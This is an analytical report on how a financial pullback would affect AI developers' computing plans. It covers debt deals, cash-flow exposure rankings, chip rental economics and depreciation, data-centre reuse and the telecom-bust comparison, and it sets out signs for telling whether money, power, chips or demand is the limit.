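SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, so xAI no longer has to raise money on its own. SpaceX has an investment-grade rating and earns money from rocket launches and Starlink satellite internet. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from businesses other than AI data centers, according to The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX raised US$40 billion in debt deal, predicts neocloud shakeout*. He has an interest in saying this because SpaceX competes with neoclouds, which rent out AI computing capacity, but SpaceX's reported US$40 billion debt deal supports the claim.

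On November 20, Apollo and Goldman Sachs priced about $44 billion of notes to buy Nvidia chips and related equipment for SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Handed SpaceX $44 Billion for AI Chips* (2026). Investors wanted more notes than were on offer, so the two firms enlarged the sale. Plenty of lenders were willing to lend against chips, then, at least with SpaceX paying the rent. (Bloomberg put the debt at $32 billion, as reported by Business Standard, and it isn't clear why the figures differ.)

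An entity managed by Apollo will lease the chips to SpaceX as they arrive in the first half of 2027. Rent starts on delivery, so SpaceX may have to pay before the chips generate revenue. A day after the sale, Musk warned that the industry's cash shortage would be "nuts next year".

SpaceX expects capital expenditures of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, more than twice its third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion. AI brought in $7.6 billion of that revenue, and the AI unit made its first profit, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says SpaceX closed $40 billion debt deal for AI chips*.

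Much of this income comes from rivals. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX closes $40 billion debt financing for GPUs* (2026). With Anthropic's full payments, this comes to about $12 billion a quarter, well above SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter.

If Anthropic left, SpaceX would lose most of that income but get the chips back. If Starlink and launches earned enough to cover SpaceX's debt payments, xAI could use those chips to train Grok. A slump could therefore hurt SpaceX's finances but give xAI more computing power for its largest training run.

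### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies whose large advertising profits no longer cover the cost of new data centers. Alphabet's free cash flow was −$5.9 billion in the second quarter, its first negative figure in 22 years as a public company, according to CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Analysts expect it to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026).

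Alphabet and Meta could do without outside money by making much smaller cuts than OpenAI would need. IBTimes UK reports that Alphabet generated $42.3 billion of cash from operations in the third quarter and spent $51.4 billion on capex. If it had cut capex by 18%, it would have needed no outside money and would still have spent about three-quarters more than a year earlier. Meta (2026) reported $32.8 billion of cash from operations and $34.9 billion of capex, so a 6% cut would have been enough. To do without outside money, OpenAI would have to cut its total spending this year by more than half.

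The protection could weaken quickly if capex keeps rising. The next table shows how long each company's cash would last at several levels of 2027 capex, assuming operating cash flow stays at its third-quarter rate and the company raises no new money. One investor told CNA that capex of $300 billion by Alphabet could scare the market. The figures for Meta are forecasts from Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Stock Just Took an Unexpexted Hit. Here’s Why Investors Are Spooked* (2026).

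| Company | Capex in 2027 | Cash shortfall | Cash would last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | $300 billion | $131 billion | 24 months |
| Meta | $174 billion | $43 billion | 23 months |
| Meta | $215 billion | $84 billion | 12 months |
| Meta | $280 billion | $149 billion | 7 months |

These shortfalls are probably overestimates, because both companies' revenue is growing. Analysts who expect Meta to spend $174 billion on capex think it will burn only a little over $20 billion of cash. But Meta has a smaller cushion. It has $82 billion of cash and securities, compared with Alphabet's $265 billion, and its settlement with state attorneys general will cost up to $18.6 billion.

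Meta also has no established cloud business to rent out its spare capacity. Zuckerberg said in July he expected to build a large business serving outside customers, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta cash flow craters as Zuckerberg doubles down on AI spending* (2026). Meta plans to double its computing power to 14 GW in 2027, and its finance chief has said it won't reconsider its pace until "'28 and beyond".

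Alphabet can rent out capacity, but this makes some of its revenue depend on one of its main competitors. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google, or 22% of Google Cloud's $561 billion backlog. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Alphabet would lose revenue it expects, though DeepMind could use some of the chips.

### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon train their own models, but most of their exposure comes from supplying OpenAI and Anthropic. Contracts with the two developers could make up more than 40% of the backlog at both Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Microsoft and Amazon also own shares in the developers, so if either developer failed, they would lose money on their investment as well as revenue from its contracts.

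Microsoft is in the better position because its free cash flow is still positive. Either company could survive losing its largest AI customer. Each would still have its data centers, and could use them to train its own models or rent them to the remaining customers.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

France's Mistral works on a much smaller scale. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, of which €1.3 billion came from ASML, the Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. OpenAI burns that much in a little over two weeks. Like OpenAI, Mistral relies on investors, but it needs far less from them. Industrial or government backers may also want a European supplier even when AI shares are falling. A pullback could still threaten Mistral, but that would have little effect on the size of the world's largest training run.

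Chinese developers have several sources of funding. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large consumer businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that the mix of state investment, subsidies and private capital would partly protect China from a slump, and that cheap open models would help its developers win customers abroad. The article also predicted that language models would stop improving, which has not happened. Its funding argument doesn't depend on that prediction, but the article gives no figures for how much the Chinese state would provide.

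US export controls restrict which chips Chinese developers can buy, so access to chips may limit their training runs regardless of funding. If American companies ordered fewer chips, Nvidia would have more to sell, but whether Chinese developers could buy them would depend more on US export policy than on lenders.

### Who suffers most under each shock

Developers are ranked below from most to least exposed, based on how much a pullback would likely damage their computing plans over the next two to three years. The order is a judgment rather than a calculation, and developers ranked next to each other could easily swap places.

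| Rank | AI revenue falls short | Lenders pull back | Share prices fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| 2 | Anthropic | SpaceX | Meta |
| 3 | SpaceX | Anthropic | SpaceX |
| 4 | Amazon | Meta | Alphabet |
| 5 | Microsoft | Amazon | Anthropic |
| 6 | Alphabet | Alphabet | Amazon |
| 7 | Meta | Microsoft | Microsoft |

OpenAI is the most exposed developer in every ranking because it loses the most cash, depends on Oracle's ability to borrow, and has to sell more shares soon. The order of the other developers changes a lot from one ranking to the next.

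A revenue shortfall hurts Anthropic more than SpaceX because Anthropic has no other business. Meta comes last because it sells little AI to other companies. The column's ranking applies when demand for AI is weak everywhere. If customers instead switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic would gain. If the shortfall came with a recession, advertising revenue would fall too, and Meta and Alphabet would move up the ranking.

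When lenders pull back, SpaceX becomes more exposed than Anthropic because it has to finance its own chips and its capex is more than twice its revenue. Anthropic has over $200 billion and could prepay suppliers who cannot borrow. This is the least certain part of the ranking, since SpaceX has just sold $44 billion of notes in a bad market, while some of Anthropic's landlords still have to find lenders.

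Anthropic gets its best ranking when share prices fall, because it has already sold its shares. Meta may sell up to $95 billion of new shares. Alphabet plans to sell nearly as much, but could wait because it has three times as much cash as Meta.

### Whether the survivors could keep growing

The largest training run could shrink less than the industry does, because it needs only one developer with enough chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1 million. If OpenAI had given up half of its chips and Anthropic had rented that half, Anthropic would have had about 1.85 million. An Anthropic training run using the same fraction of its chips would then have been 85% larger, even though the total number of chips had not changed.

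One developer can quickly start using another's chips, as Anthropic did when it rented xAI's first large data center in May. Researchers can move even faster. They receive much of their pay in shares, so a falling valuation gives them a reason to take what they have learned to a stronger company.

A surviving developer would have to pay for any computing capacity it took over from OpenAI. Anthropic has already ordered more computing capacity than its current revenue can support. Alphabet could afford more, but its shareholders are unhappy with its current spending. OpenAI's suppliers would also decide who gets the machines, and Oracle might prefer a cloud customer to another AI developer. Taking over the capacity would be much easier for a developer that had also won OpenAI's customers than for one in a general slump.

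Takeovers also give the survivor only a one-time gain. If Google DeepMind, with about 12% of the world's chips, took over all of OpenAI's 11%, its computing power would not quite double. Frontier runs used to grow fourfold a year, so a doubling replaces only about six months of growth. If DeepMind held the chips of all five leading developers, it would have about 39% of the world's total, a little over three times its own share, which would replace about ten months of growth.

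## Whether surplus data centers would be reused cheaply

A developer that survived a slump could take over other companies' chips more easily if the slump made those chips cheap to rent. Owners of idle chips would have a strong reason to cut prices, because they would already have spent most of what it costs to buy and run the chips.

### Running cost and full cost

Suppose an AI chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and the building. If the owner wants the money back over four years with 10% interest, the annuity formula gives a payment of about $12,600 a year. A chip that customers use 80% of the time works about 7,000 hours a year, so the owner has to charge $1.80 an hour. Electricity costs only 11 cents per hour of use if the chip draws 1.4 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

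Once the chip is installed, switching it off doesn't recover the $40,000, so the owner gains by renting it out at any price above the running cost, even if the rent will never repay the investment.

Published figures for Nvidia's H100 give a similar result. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) uses a price of $40,000 for a chip bought in late 2023, including its share of the server, network and storage, and assumes 70% utilization. The cloud company Lyceum reports that Nvidia rates an eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip before cooling. Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other losses add 14% to power use and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour.

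This version adds the cost of the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts everything except the computers at $14 billion per gigawatt, and Epoch's cost model converts each dollar of that to an annual cost of 13 cents. The table also includes about $0.3 billion per gigawatt each year for maintenance, staff and taxes, which is the $0.9 billion annual operating cost given in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* minus about $0.6 billion for electricity.

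| Cost per hour of use | Simple example | H100 with published figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip, server and network | $1.80, including the building | $2.06 |
| Building, power equipment and cooling | Included above | $0.38 |
| Electricity | $0.11 | $0.12 |
| Maintenance, staff and taxes | Left out | $0.06 |
| Total | $1.91 | $2.62 |

The owner needs to charge $2.62 an hour to make the investment worthwhile but saves at most 18 cents an hour by switching the chip off. If rents fell to $1 an hour, the owner would earn about $5,000 a year from each chip after running costs. That is far less than the $15,000 or so a year it needs to recover what it spent, but it would still keep the chip running because switching it off would lose even more.

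A neocloud that rents its building has a higher running cost if it can end the lease, because shutting down would then also save the rent. Zeoli estimates that an older A100 chip costs about 40 cents an hour to run, nearly all of it for rented data center space, and he uses the same figure for the H100. But a neocloud with a 15-year lease has to pay for the space whether or not it runs the chips, so the added cost of running one is closer to 18 cents an hour.

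Rents have already fallen below full cost once during the boom. One-year H100 contracts dropped to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026. Early buyers could afford this because of what their chips had already earned. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second, which more than repaid its price. Someone who borrowed to buy chips just before a slump would not have those early earnings to offset low rents.

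Bankruptcy can make low rents last. If a new owner bought a used H100 from a failed neocloud for $10,000 and wanted to recover that over three years with a 10% annual return, it could charge $1.06 an hour, including 40 cents of running costs. Other owners would have to match that price or lose customers.

Cheap rents would make a large training run much more affordable. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 386,000 H100s for 100 days if they reach 30% of their peak speed, or roughly 926 million chip-hours:

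| Rent per H100 per hour | Cost of a 10^27 FLOP run |
| --- | --- |
| $2.35 (one-year contract) | $2.2 billion |
| $1.00 (severe slump) | $0.9 billion |
| $0.40 (running cost with rented space) | $0.4 billion |

The €1.7 billion Mistral raised in 2025 would have paid for such a run at $1 an hour per H100, if the company could have found that many H100s in one place. Mistral would also have had to pay for the experiments that come before a large run, which usually cost more than the run itself.

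### What would outlast a slump

How much a slump leaves behind depends on how long it lasts, because the parts of a data center age at very different rates.

| Asset | Useful life | What could shorten it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land and grid connection | Decades | No other customer nearby |
| Building, power equipment and cooling | 15 years or more | New chips that need different cooling |
| Network | 5 to 6 years in company accounts | Chips that outgrow it |
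| Chips | 3 to 9 years, depending on whom one asks | Cheaper computing from newer chips |

The power supply may still be useful if the data center closes. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *When it all comes crashing down*, Ari Peskoe, an electricity law specialist at Harvard, said that other customers could use new power plants and that long-distance transmission lines are useful in many possible futures. But he thought much of the local equipment would be unnecessary.

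The long-lived parts of a data center cost less than the computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers requires $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Suppose that after a five-year slump, a developer bought an empty data center at half price. It would save $7 billion and perhaps two or three years of construction, but would still have to spend $30 billion on new computing hardware. The discount would cut the total cost by only 16%, so a developer that couldn't raise money for a new campus probably couldn't raise enough to buy and equip a secondhand one either.

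### The telecom bust

People who expect cheap reuse often point to the fiber-optic cable that telecom companies laid in the late 1990s. According to *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026), US companies laid about 80 million miles of fiber, and 85% to 95% of it was still unused ("dark") at the peak of the boom. The surplus took about a decade to absorb. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the builders, went bankrupt, but by 2003 bandwidth was so cheap that other companies could build businesses on it.

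The sale prices were extremely low. Global Crossing listed about $22 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. Singapore Technologies Telemedia then bought 61.5% of the reorganized company for $250 million, which valued the whole of it at about $400 million, or 2% of those assets. (Part of the $22 billion was probably never worth that much, so the real discount was smaller.)

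The telecom companies thought internet traffic was growing tenfold a year when it was only doubling, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko explains in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* Tenfold annual growth would multiply traffic by 1,000 in three years, but annual doubling takes ten, so a company that built for three years of expected growth had enough capacity for about ten years.

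The owners of AI chips could not wait that long, since a chip left idle for ten years would be worthless. But they are unlikely to build such a large surplus, because buying chips takes only about six months. If the chip stock were growing 2.5-fold a year and demand suddenly stopped growing, six months of deliveries would leave about 37% of all chips idle. That would push rents down sharply, but it is far below the 85% of fiber that was dark. The share of dark fiber also overstates the telecom companies' waste, because adding extra strands costs little once the trench is open.

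Much of the expense of laying fiber was digging the trenches and installing the ducts, which last for decades. A new owner could run better fiber through an old duct fairly cheaply. The closest equivalent to the duct is a data center building with a power connection, but the chips inside it cost twice as much as the building.

Odlyzko says that British investors lost heavily in the railway mania of the 1840s, but hardly any of the lines went unused, because ticket and freight revenue covered the running expenses. AI chips should keep running through a crash for the same reason, though for years rather than generations.

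### How long chips stay useful

Michael Burry, an investor who bet against US housing before the 2008 crisis, thinks technology companies overestimate how long their chips will last. Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over its expected life, so assuming a longer life makes yearly profits look higher. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) reports Burry's estimate that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy expert at Princeton, argues that AI chips lose their economic value within a few years and wear out quickly.

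The evidence that AI chips wear out quickly is weak. Zeoli traces the claim that busy chips last only one to three years to a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet engineer. Another common figure, a failure rate of 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, in which faulty chips or memory interrupted the run 220 times during 54 days on 16,384 H100s. But Meta was counting interruptions, not permanent failures, and a restart fixes most memory errors.

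Operators of Delta, a US research cluster, replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year, but these rates are based on only six replacements. Oak Ridge National Laboratory provides stronger evidence. It ran 27,756 older V100 chips for five and a half years, usually at high load, and only 0.4% of them had a serious memory error. Google Cloud rented out its P100 chips until nine years after their launch.

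Companies disagree about how long to assume servers last in their accounts. In January 2025, Meta extended the estimated life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion, according to *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next* (Feeley, 2026). Amazon shortened the estimated life of some of its servers from six years to five in the same year. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier.

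Zuckerberg's comment shows that old chips are valuable during a shortage, but it is little evidence of what they would be worth in a slump. Rajgopal points out that so few used AI chips change hands that shortages and gluts can move prices a lot. In October 2026, used H100s sold for $25,000 to $35,000, compared with about $31,000 for a new one, according to CloudZero (2026). Buyers wouldn't normally pay the price of a new chip for a used one, so they must have been very short of computing power.

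Reuse depends on how long rents stay above running costs. The table starts from Zeoli's contract rate of $2.35 for an H100 and shows when the rent would reach 40 cents.

| Path of H100 rents | Years until the rent only covers running costs |
| --- | --- |
| Fall 18% a year | 8.9 |
| Halve at once, then fall 18% a year | 5.4 |
| Fall 30% a year | 5.0 |
| Fall 40% a year | 3.5 |

An A100's rental price has fallen by about 18% a year since 2020 but is still roughly three times its running cost. At that rate of decline, an H100 would be worth running for another five years even if its rental price suddenly halved. Burry could still be right about profits, because a chip that earns 60 cents an hour after running costs is a bad investment for someone who paid $40,000, even if it is useful to its next owner.

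A slump might keep old chips running longer. When power is scarce, an owner may remove working H100s to free electricity for newer chips. If nobody is buying new chips, the old ones can stay in use.

### Which surplus could train a frontier model

A frontier training run needs many similar chips with very fast connections between them. Usually, each chip works on part of a step, then all the chips exchange results before starting the next, so the slowest chip or connection holds up the rest. If half of the chips are twice as fast as the others but every chip gets the same amount of work, the fast half spends half its time waiting and the cluster loses a third of its potential speed.

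Serving customers is much less demanding because a small group of chips can answer a question without waiting for other groups. Many experiments are also small enough to run at a single modest site. In reinforcement learning, scattered sites can run the model's attempts at tasks, but updating a large model still requires a well-connected cluster.

Surplus capacity will probably come in clusters too small for the largest runs. Elon Musk wrote in November that rents were rising for large training clusters and falling for those with fewer than about 5,000 chips, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). Five thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 30% of peak speed, which is a third of the limit Anthropic gave for most of its 2026 models.

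Musk was explaining why SpaceX had just cut its prices, so he had an incentive to make the market for large clusters sound healthy. The price cut doesn't support him much. Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, cites a SemiAnalysis report that the cut brought small customers' rents per chip closer to the lower bulk rates that Anthropic and Google already paid, so SpaceX was probably removing a markup for small orders.

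Small sites can still help indirectly. A developer could serve its customers from cheap rented chips elsewhere and use its best-connected cluster for training. If it had 500,000 H100-equivalents at one campus and used 30% of them to serve customers, this would free up 150,000 for training.

Kshirsagar doubts that old chips would help newcomers the way cheap fiber did, because the largest companies can afford the latest hardware. Whether old chips would help depends on how far their prices fall. If computing power per dollar improves by 30% to 49% a year, new chips offer 2.2 to 3.3 times as much per dollar after three years. A three-year-old chip is then a better buy than a new one if it costs less than about 30% to 46% of its original price, ignoring the extra electricity it uses. Prices could fall that far in a severe slump, but in October they were far above that level.

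### Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1

The best recent example of one developer taking over another's computing power is the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which xAI built to train its Grok models. In May 2026, SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, rented the whole data center to Anthropic. The site has over 220,000 Nvidia chips, a mix of H100s, H200s and newer GB200s, according to Thubron's *SpaceX will help power Claude with 220,000 Nvidia GPUs*.

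SpaceX had tried to combine Colossus 1 with two other campuses more than ten miles away. Delays in the connections, an aging network and the mix of chips made this difficult, according to a Bloomberg report described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* relays a report that the Colossus chips achieved only about 11% of their peak speed, compared with 40% at rival developers.

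In 100 days, 300,000 H100-equivalents could do about 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP at 40% of their peak speed but only 2.9 × 10^26 at 11%. A developer that took over a poorly connected site might therefore get less than a third of the training compute that the same chips would provide at a well-connected one.

Anthropic said it would mainly use Colossus 1 to serve customers. The extra capacity let it raise usage limits for its Claude Code programming tool and remove restrictions at busy times, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Shane Greenstein, a Harvard business professor, had told Transformer that data centers built for training are often in the wrong places to serve customers and could become stranded. Colossus 1 is a counterexample, at least while AI customers are short of computing power. GPU data centers could still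 become stranded, because they are poor at storage and most other ordinary computing and so have few uses outside AI.

The transfer was quick, with capacity arriving in May and June, but very expensive. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the original price of $1.25 billion a month covered about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. That is about $5.27 per chip per hour, around twice the full cost of an H100 in the earlier table. Some of the chips are newer and cost more, but Epoch AI also thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium.

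Colossus 1 therefore shows that a company can start using a rival's data center within weeks, but not what would happen to prices in a glut. Anthropic rented it because computing power was scarce, and SpaceX was under no pressure to sell.

A better test may come in early 2027. Anthropic reportedly won't renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200 chips, and SpaceX is offering them to others at around $5 an hour. That is 23% below a recent market price of $6.53 but about 12 times Zeoli's estimate of running costs. SpaceX told regulators in June that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", and that claim will look reasonable if it rents out the H200s at close to $5. Musk says Anthropic is likely to rent much more from SpaceX overall, although IT之家 reports that an Anthropic executive told analysts the agreements would end by mid-2027.

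### What would keep rents high

Long contracts keep many chips off the market. CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 that keeps some of its A100s rented until 2029, nine years after that chip's release. A customer with a take-or-pay contract may have no right to rent its idle chips to anyone else, and it still owes the old price if rents fall. The developers with the largest commitments, OpenAI and Anthropic, would therefore gain less from a glut than a company that had waited to sign.

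A neocloud's bankruptcy would not necessarily put its chips on the market either. Waters (2026) reports in *The Pump Before the Dump* that Morgan Stanley and Mitsubishi UFJ are arranging a $4.5 billion loan to CoreWeave, secured by chips and tied to a contract with Meta. If CoreWeave failed, the lenders would want Meta to keep using the chips and paying for them. Chips would also stay off the market if the guarantor of a backstop took over the capacity itself.

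If there is no such customer, lenders might hold back the chips they seize, since selling tens of thousands at once would lower their price. But a lender that stored an H100 for a year instead of earning $1 an hour from it would give up about $3,700 after running costs, and would then own an older chip. Lenders could therefore delay a fall in chip prices by some months, but probably not for years.

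Unmet demand matters most, because when customers are waiting, someone will rent a failed company's chips almost immediately. During the shortage of computing power in early 2026, OpenAI cut back its video generator Sora to free up chips for its main services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026).

In November, after new US export rules cut off many of their Chinese customers, data centers in Asia began offering the spare capacity to US buyers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Rents for Nvidia's B300 chip fell about 7% that month, so the surplus had only a modest effect on prices. This was a small test, though, because the surplus came from just one region.

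A pullback creates cheap surplus computing only if demand for AI is weak. If lenders refuse to fund new data centers while customers still want more AI, the supply of chips grows more slowly than demand, and existing chips become more expensive. Weak demand also leaves developers with less revenue to spend on training and less reason to expect a larger model to pay for itself.

Cheap chips would not help much in a credit squeeze. They could help a lot if AI revenue collapsed, but mainly a company that still had money from other sources. Google is the obvious candidate, but it already has many chips of its own linked by fast networks.

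### Whether training would catch up afterwards

Even if cheap chips could not stop a pullback from making training runs smaller, the effect might be temporary. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple models of what happens after a pause in the growth of training runs. In one, developers jump to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves them permanently two years behind. AI Impacts thinks the actual outcome would be somewhere in between.

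The article is mainly about a government limit on training, during which companies could keep buying chips for other purposes and then use them for a huge run when the limit ended. In a capital pullback, nobody buys those chips. AI Impacts itself says that the catch-up argument doesn't apply when the cost of compute rises.

The earlier model of the chip stock shows how much difference this makes. Suppose spending stays flat for two years and then grows 70% a year again, while a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year. The stock starts at 100:

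| Stock of chips | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No pause | 575 | 1,298 | 2,897 | 6,429 |
| Two-year pause | 300 | 551 | 1,104 | 2,326 |
| Size of the gap | 1.9 times | 2.4 times | 2.6 times | 2.8 times |

The gap keeps widening for a while after spending recovers, because spending resumes from a lower level. It settles at about 2.9 times, which leaves the stock roughly 16 months behind. To catch up completely in the third year, companies would have to spend 6.8 times what they spent in each year of the pause. Chipmakers could hardly supply that many chips, because a new factory takes four to five years to build and they would have had little reason to start one during the slump.

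If builders finished their data centers and power connections during the slump but left them partly empty, developers could fill them with chips within months once investment resumed. The stock of chips might then grow faster than it did before the slump for a year or so, limited by chip factory output.

A single training run could catch up more easily than the stock of chips, because a developer can give the run a larger share of its chips. But after two years of flat spending, a run that had used 10% of the developer's chips would need about half of them to return to its old trend.

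AI Impacts also gives reasons why a sudden jump might work badly. Developers learn from each large run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would probably go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 the year before. AI progress also brings in revenue, investors and researchers, which speed up further progress. A slump would weaken those effects when developers needed them to catch up.

However, researchers would keep improving their methods with the chips they had, so the first large model after a pause could be much better than its size would suggest. Training compute seems more likely to resume its old growth rate from a lower level than to catch up fully with the earlier trend. Even resuming that rate assumes investors would be willing to raise spending by 70% a year again, after a slump in which many had lost money.

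## How to tell whether money, power or chips is the limit

A data center can open late because lenders refused to fund it, a power line was late, the chips didn't arrive or the tenant lost interest. These causes are easy to confuse because a company that runs short of one resource often loses access to another.

### The test

An input is the limit if adding one more unit of it, and nothing else, would increase working capacity. Suppose a company has buildings with enough power for 300 MW of computers but chips for only 200 MW. Another megawatt of chips would add a megawatt of working capacity, while another building would stand empty, so chips are the limit. If chips for another 200 MW then arrived, the company would have chips for 400 MW but power for only 300 MW, and buildings with power would become the limit.

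In November 2025, Microsoft had chips it could not plug in because it didn't have enough buildings with power ready for them, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on the BG2 podcast. Buying more chips would not have given the company more usable computing capacity.

The test is harder to apply to money, because money buys the other inputs. With an extra billion dollars, a company could buy chips in about six months and put up a building in one to two years, but it couldn't finish a transmission line by next month. So the test has to be whether another dollar, at current prices and delivery times, would add working capacity by a given date. For the same company, the answer might be no for early 2027 and yes for 2028.

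Demand can also be the limit. If customers and researchers would not use more chips, then extra money, power or chips will not increase the computing capacity in use.

### The signs

Outsiders can't run this experiment, but they can look at prices, delays and unfinished deals. The table shows what each shortage would usually look like on its own.

| Sign | Scarce money | Scarce power | Scarce chips | Weak demand |
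| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip rental prices | High or rising | High or rising | High or rising | Falling |
| Delivery times for chips and memory | Shorter, as some buyers can't pay | Shorter, with chips waiting in storage | Long, with price increases | Shorter, with discounts |
| Prices of sites with power | Falling | Rising | Little changed | Falling |
| Spreads | Wider even for projects with good tenants | Wider for late projects | Little changed | Wider for borrowers that rely on AI revenue |
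| Unfinanced sites with permits and power | Many, including some with tenants | Few | Few | Many, mostly without tenants |
| Supplier lending | Rising, to replace other lenders | Little changed | Little needed | Rising, to keep sales up |
| Reasons given for changing capex | Cost of borrowing, cash flow | Late connections or buildings | Late chips, expensive parts | Unused capacity, slow sales |

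Rental prices are the first thing to check, because a shortage of money, power or chips keeps them high. If they are high, delivery times and the prices of sites with power help to identify which input is scarce. A builder can sell a power connection for a lot when power is scarce, but not when every potential buyer is struggling to borrow.

### Scarce money or weak demand

Scarce money and weak demand are the hardest cases to tell apart, because both leave sites without financing, widen spreads and give suppliers a reason to lend to their own customers. Money is scarce if rents stay high while lenders turn down sites that are ready to build. If rents fall and chips stand idle, lenders are responding to weak demand.

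What counts as "high" depends on the return investors require. The owner of the $40,000 chip in the earlier example has to charge $1.91 an hour, including electricity, to earn a 10% return over four years. If investors demand 17.5%, about what CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield, the required rent rises to $2.21.

| Rent per chip-hour | Worth buying at 10%? | Worth buying at 17.5%? | Likely problem if nobody buys |
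| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.50 | Yes | Yes | Lenders refuse at any reasonable rate |
| $2.00 | Yes | No | Money is too expensive |
| $1.50 | No | No | Customers won't pay enough |

Lenders care about the average rent they expect over the whole life of the loan. If today's rent is $2.50 but they expect it to be $1.50 by 2028, they may refuse to lend even though chips are scarce now. Rents on three- to five-year contracts are therefore more informative than hourly ones, because they reflect what customers expect over the next few years.

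A capital pullback can also weaken demand for chips. Many AI start-ups rent chips with their investors' money. If the investors stop funding them, the start-ups give up their chips and rents fall, though people may want the start-ups' products as much as before. This would look like weak demand in every row of the table, and only the start-ups' accounts would show that the cause was a loss of funding.

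### Chip rents from October to December 2026

Rents for Nvidia's chips were still very high in late October. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the price tracker Ornn showing that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200 and 120% for the newer B200. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) also uses Ornn's data but gives 143% and 111%. AI shares and bonds were already falling by then, so lenders and shareholders had become nervous before rents showed any weakness.

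Rents for the newest chips fell in November, but estimates of the drop vary widely. The table combines figures from Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026), NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* (2026), which relays reporting from The Information, and IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Sen reports SpaceX's price cut.

| What customers rent | Period | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
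| B300, by the hour | October to late November | −7%, to $7.19 |
| B200, on demand | November 8 to 24 | −9%, then a small rebound |
| B300 and GB300, under contract | November | −10% |
| Two Blackwell chips, for 3 to 5 years | Against the October average | Up to −20% |
| SpaceX's small Blackwell clusters, asking price | Late November | −20% to −35% |
| Some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, for several years | "Recent weeks" | −30% to −40% |

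One unnamed executive at a company that runs AI models for others reported the largest fall, and the 20% figure comes from the chief executive of a small company, Featherless AI, describing his own deals. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that SpaceX's cut, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, applies only to small clusters for short periods, and that New Street Research doesn't consider it a price collapse. The 10% fall in contract prices that SemiAnalysis reported on December 4 is probably the best single estimate for the market.

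A 10% fall doesn't undo much of the year's increase. If a chip's rent had risen 111% by October and then fell 10%, it would still be about 90% higher than in January. Early in 2026, H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level, a bigger drop than most of the November estimates, but they began to recover in April and May.

Part of the November fall in rents came from Asian data centers offering capacity after the US export rule of November 16 cut off their Chinese customers. An unusual number of used B300 systems also came up for sale. Freedom Bunker reports that B300 rents inside China rose nearly 10% from mid-November, while US rents fell. If demand had weakened everywhere, rents should have fallen in both places.

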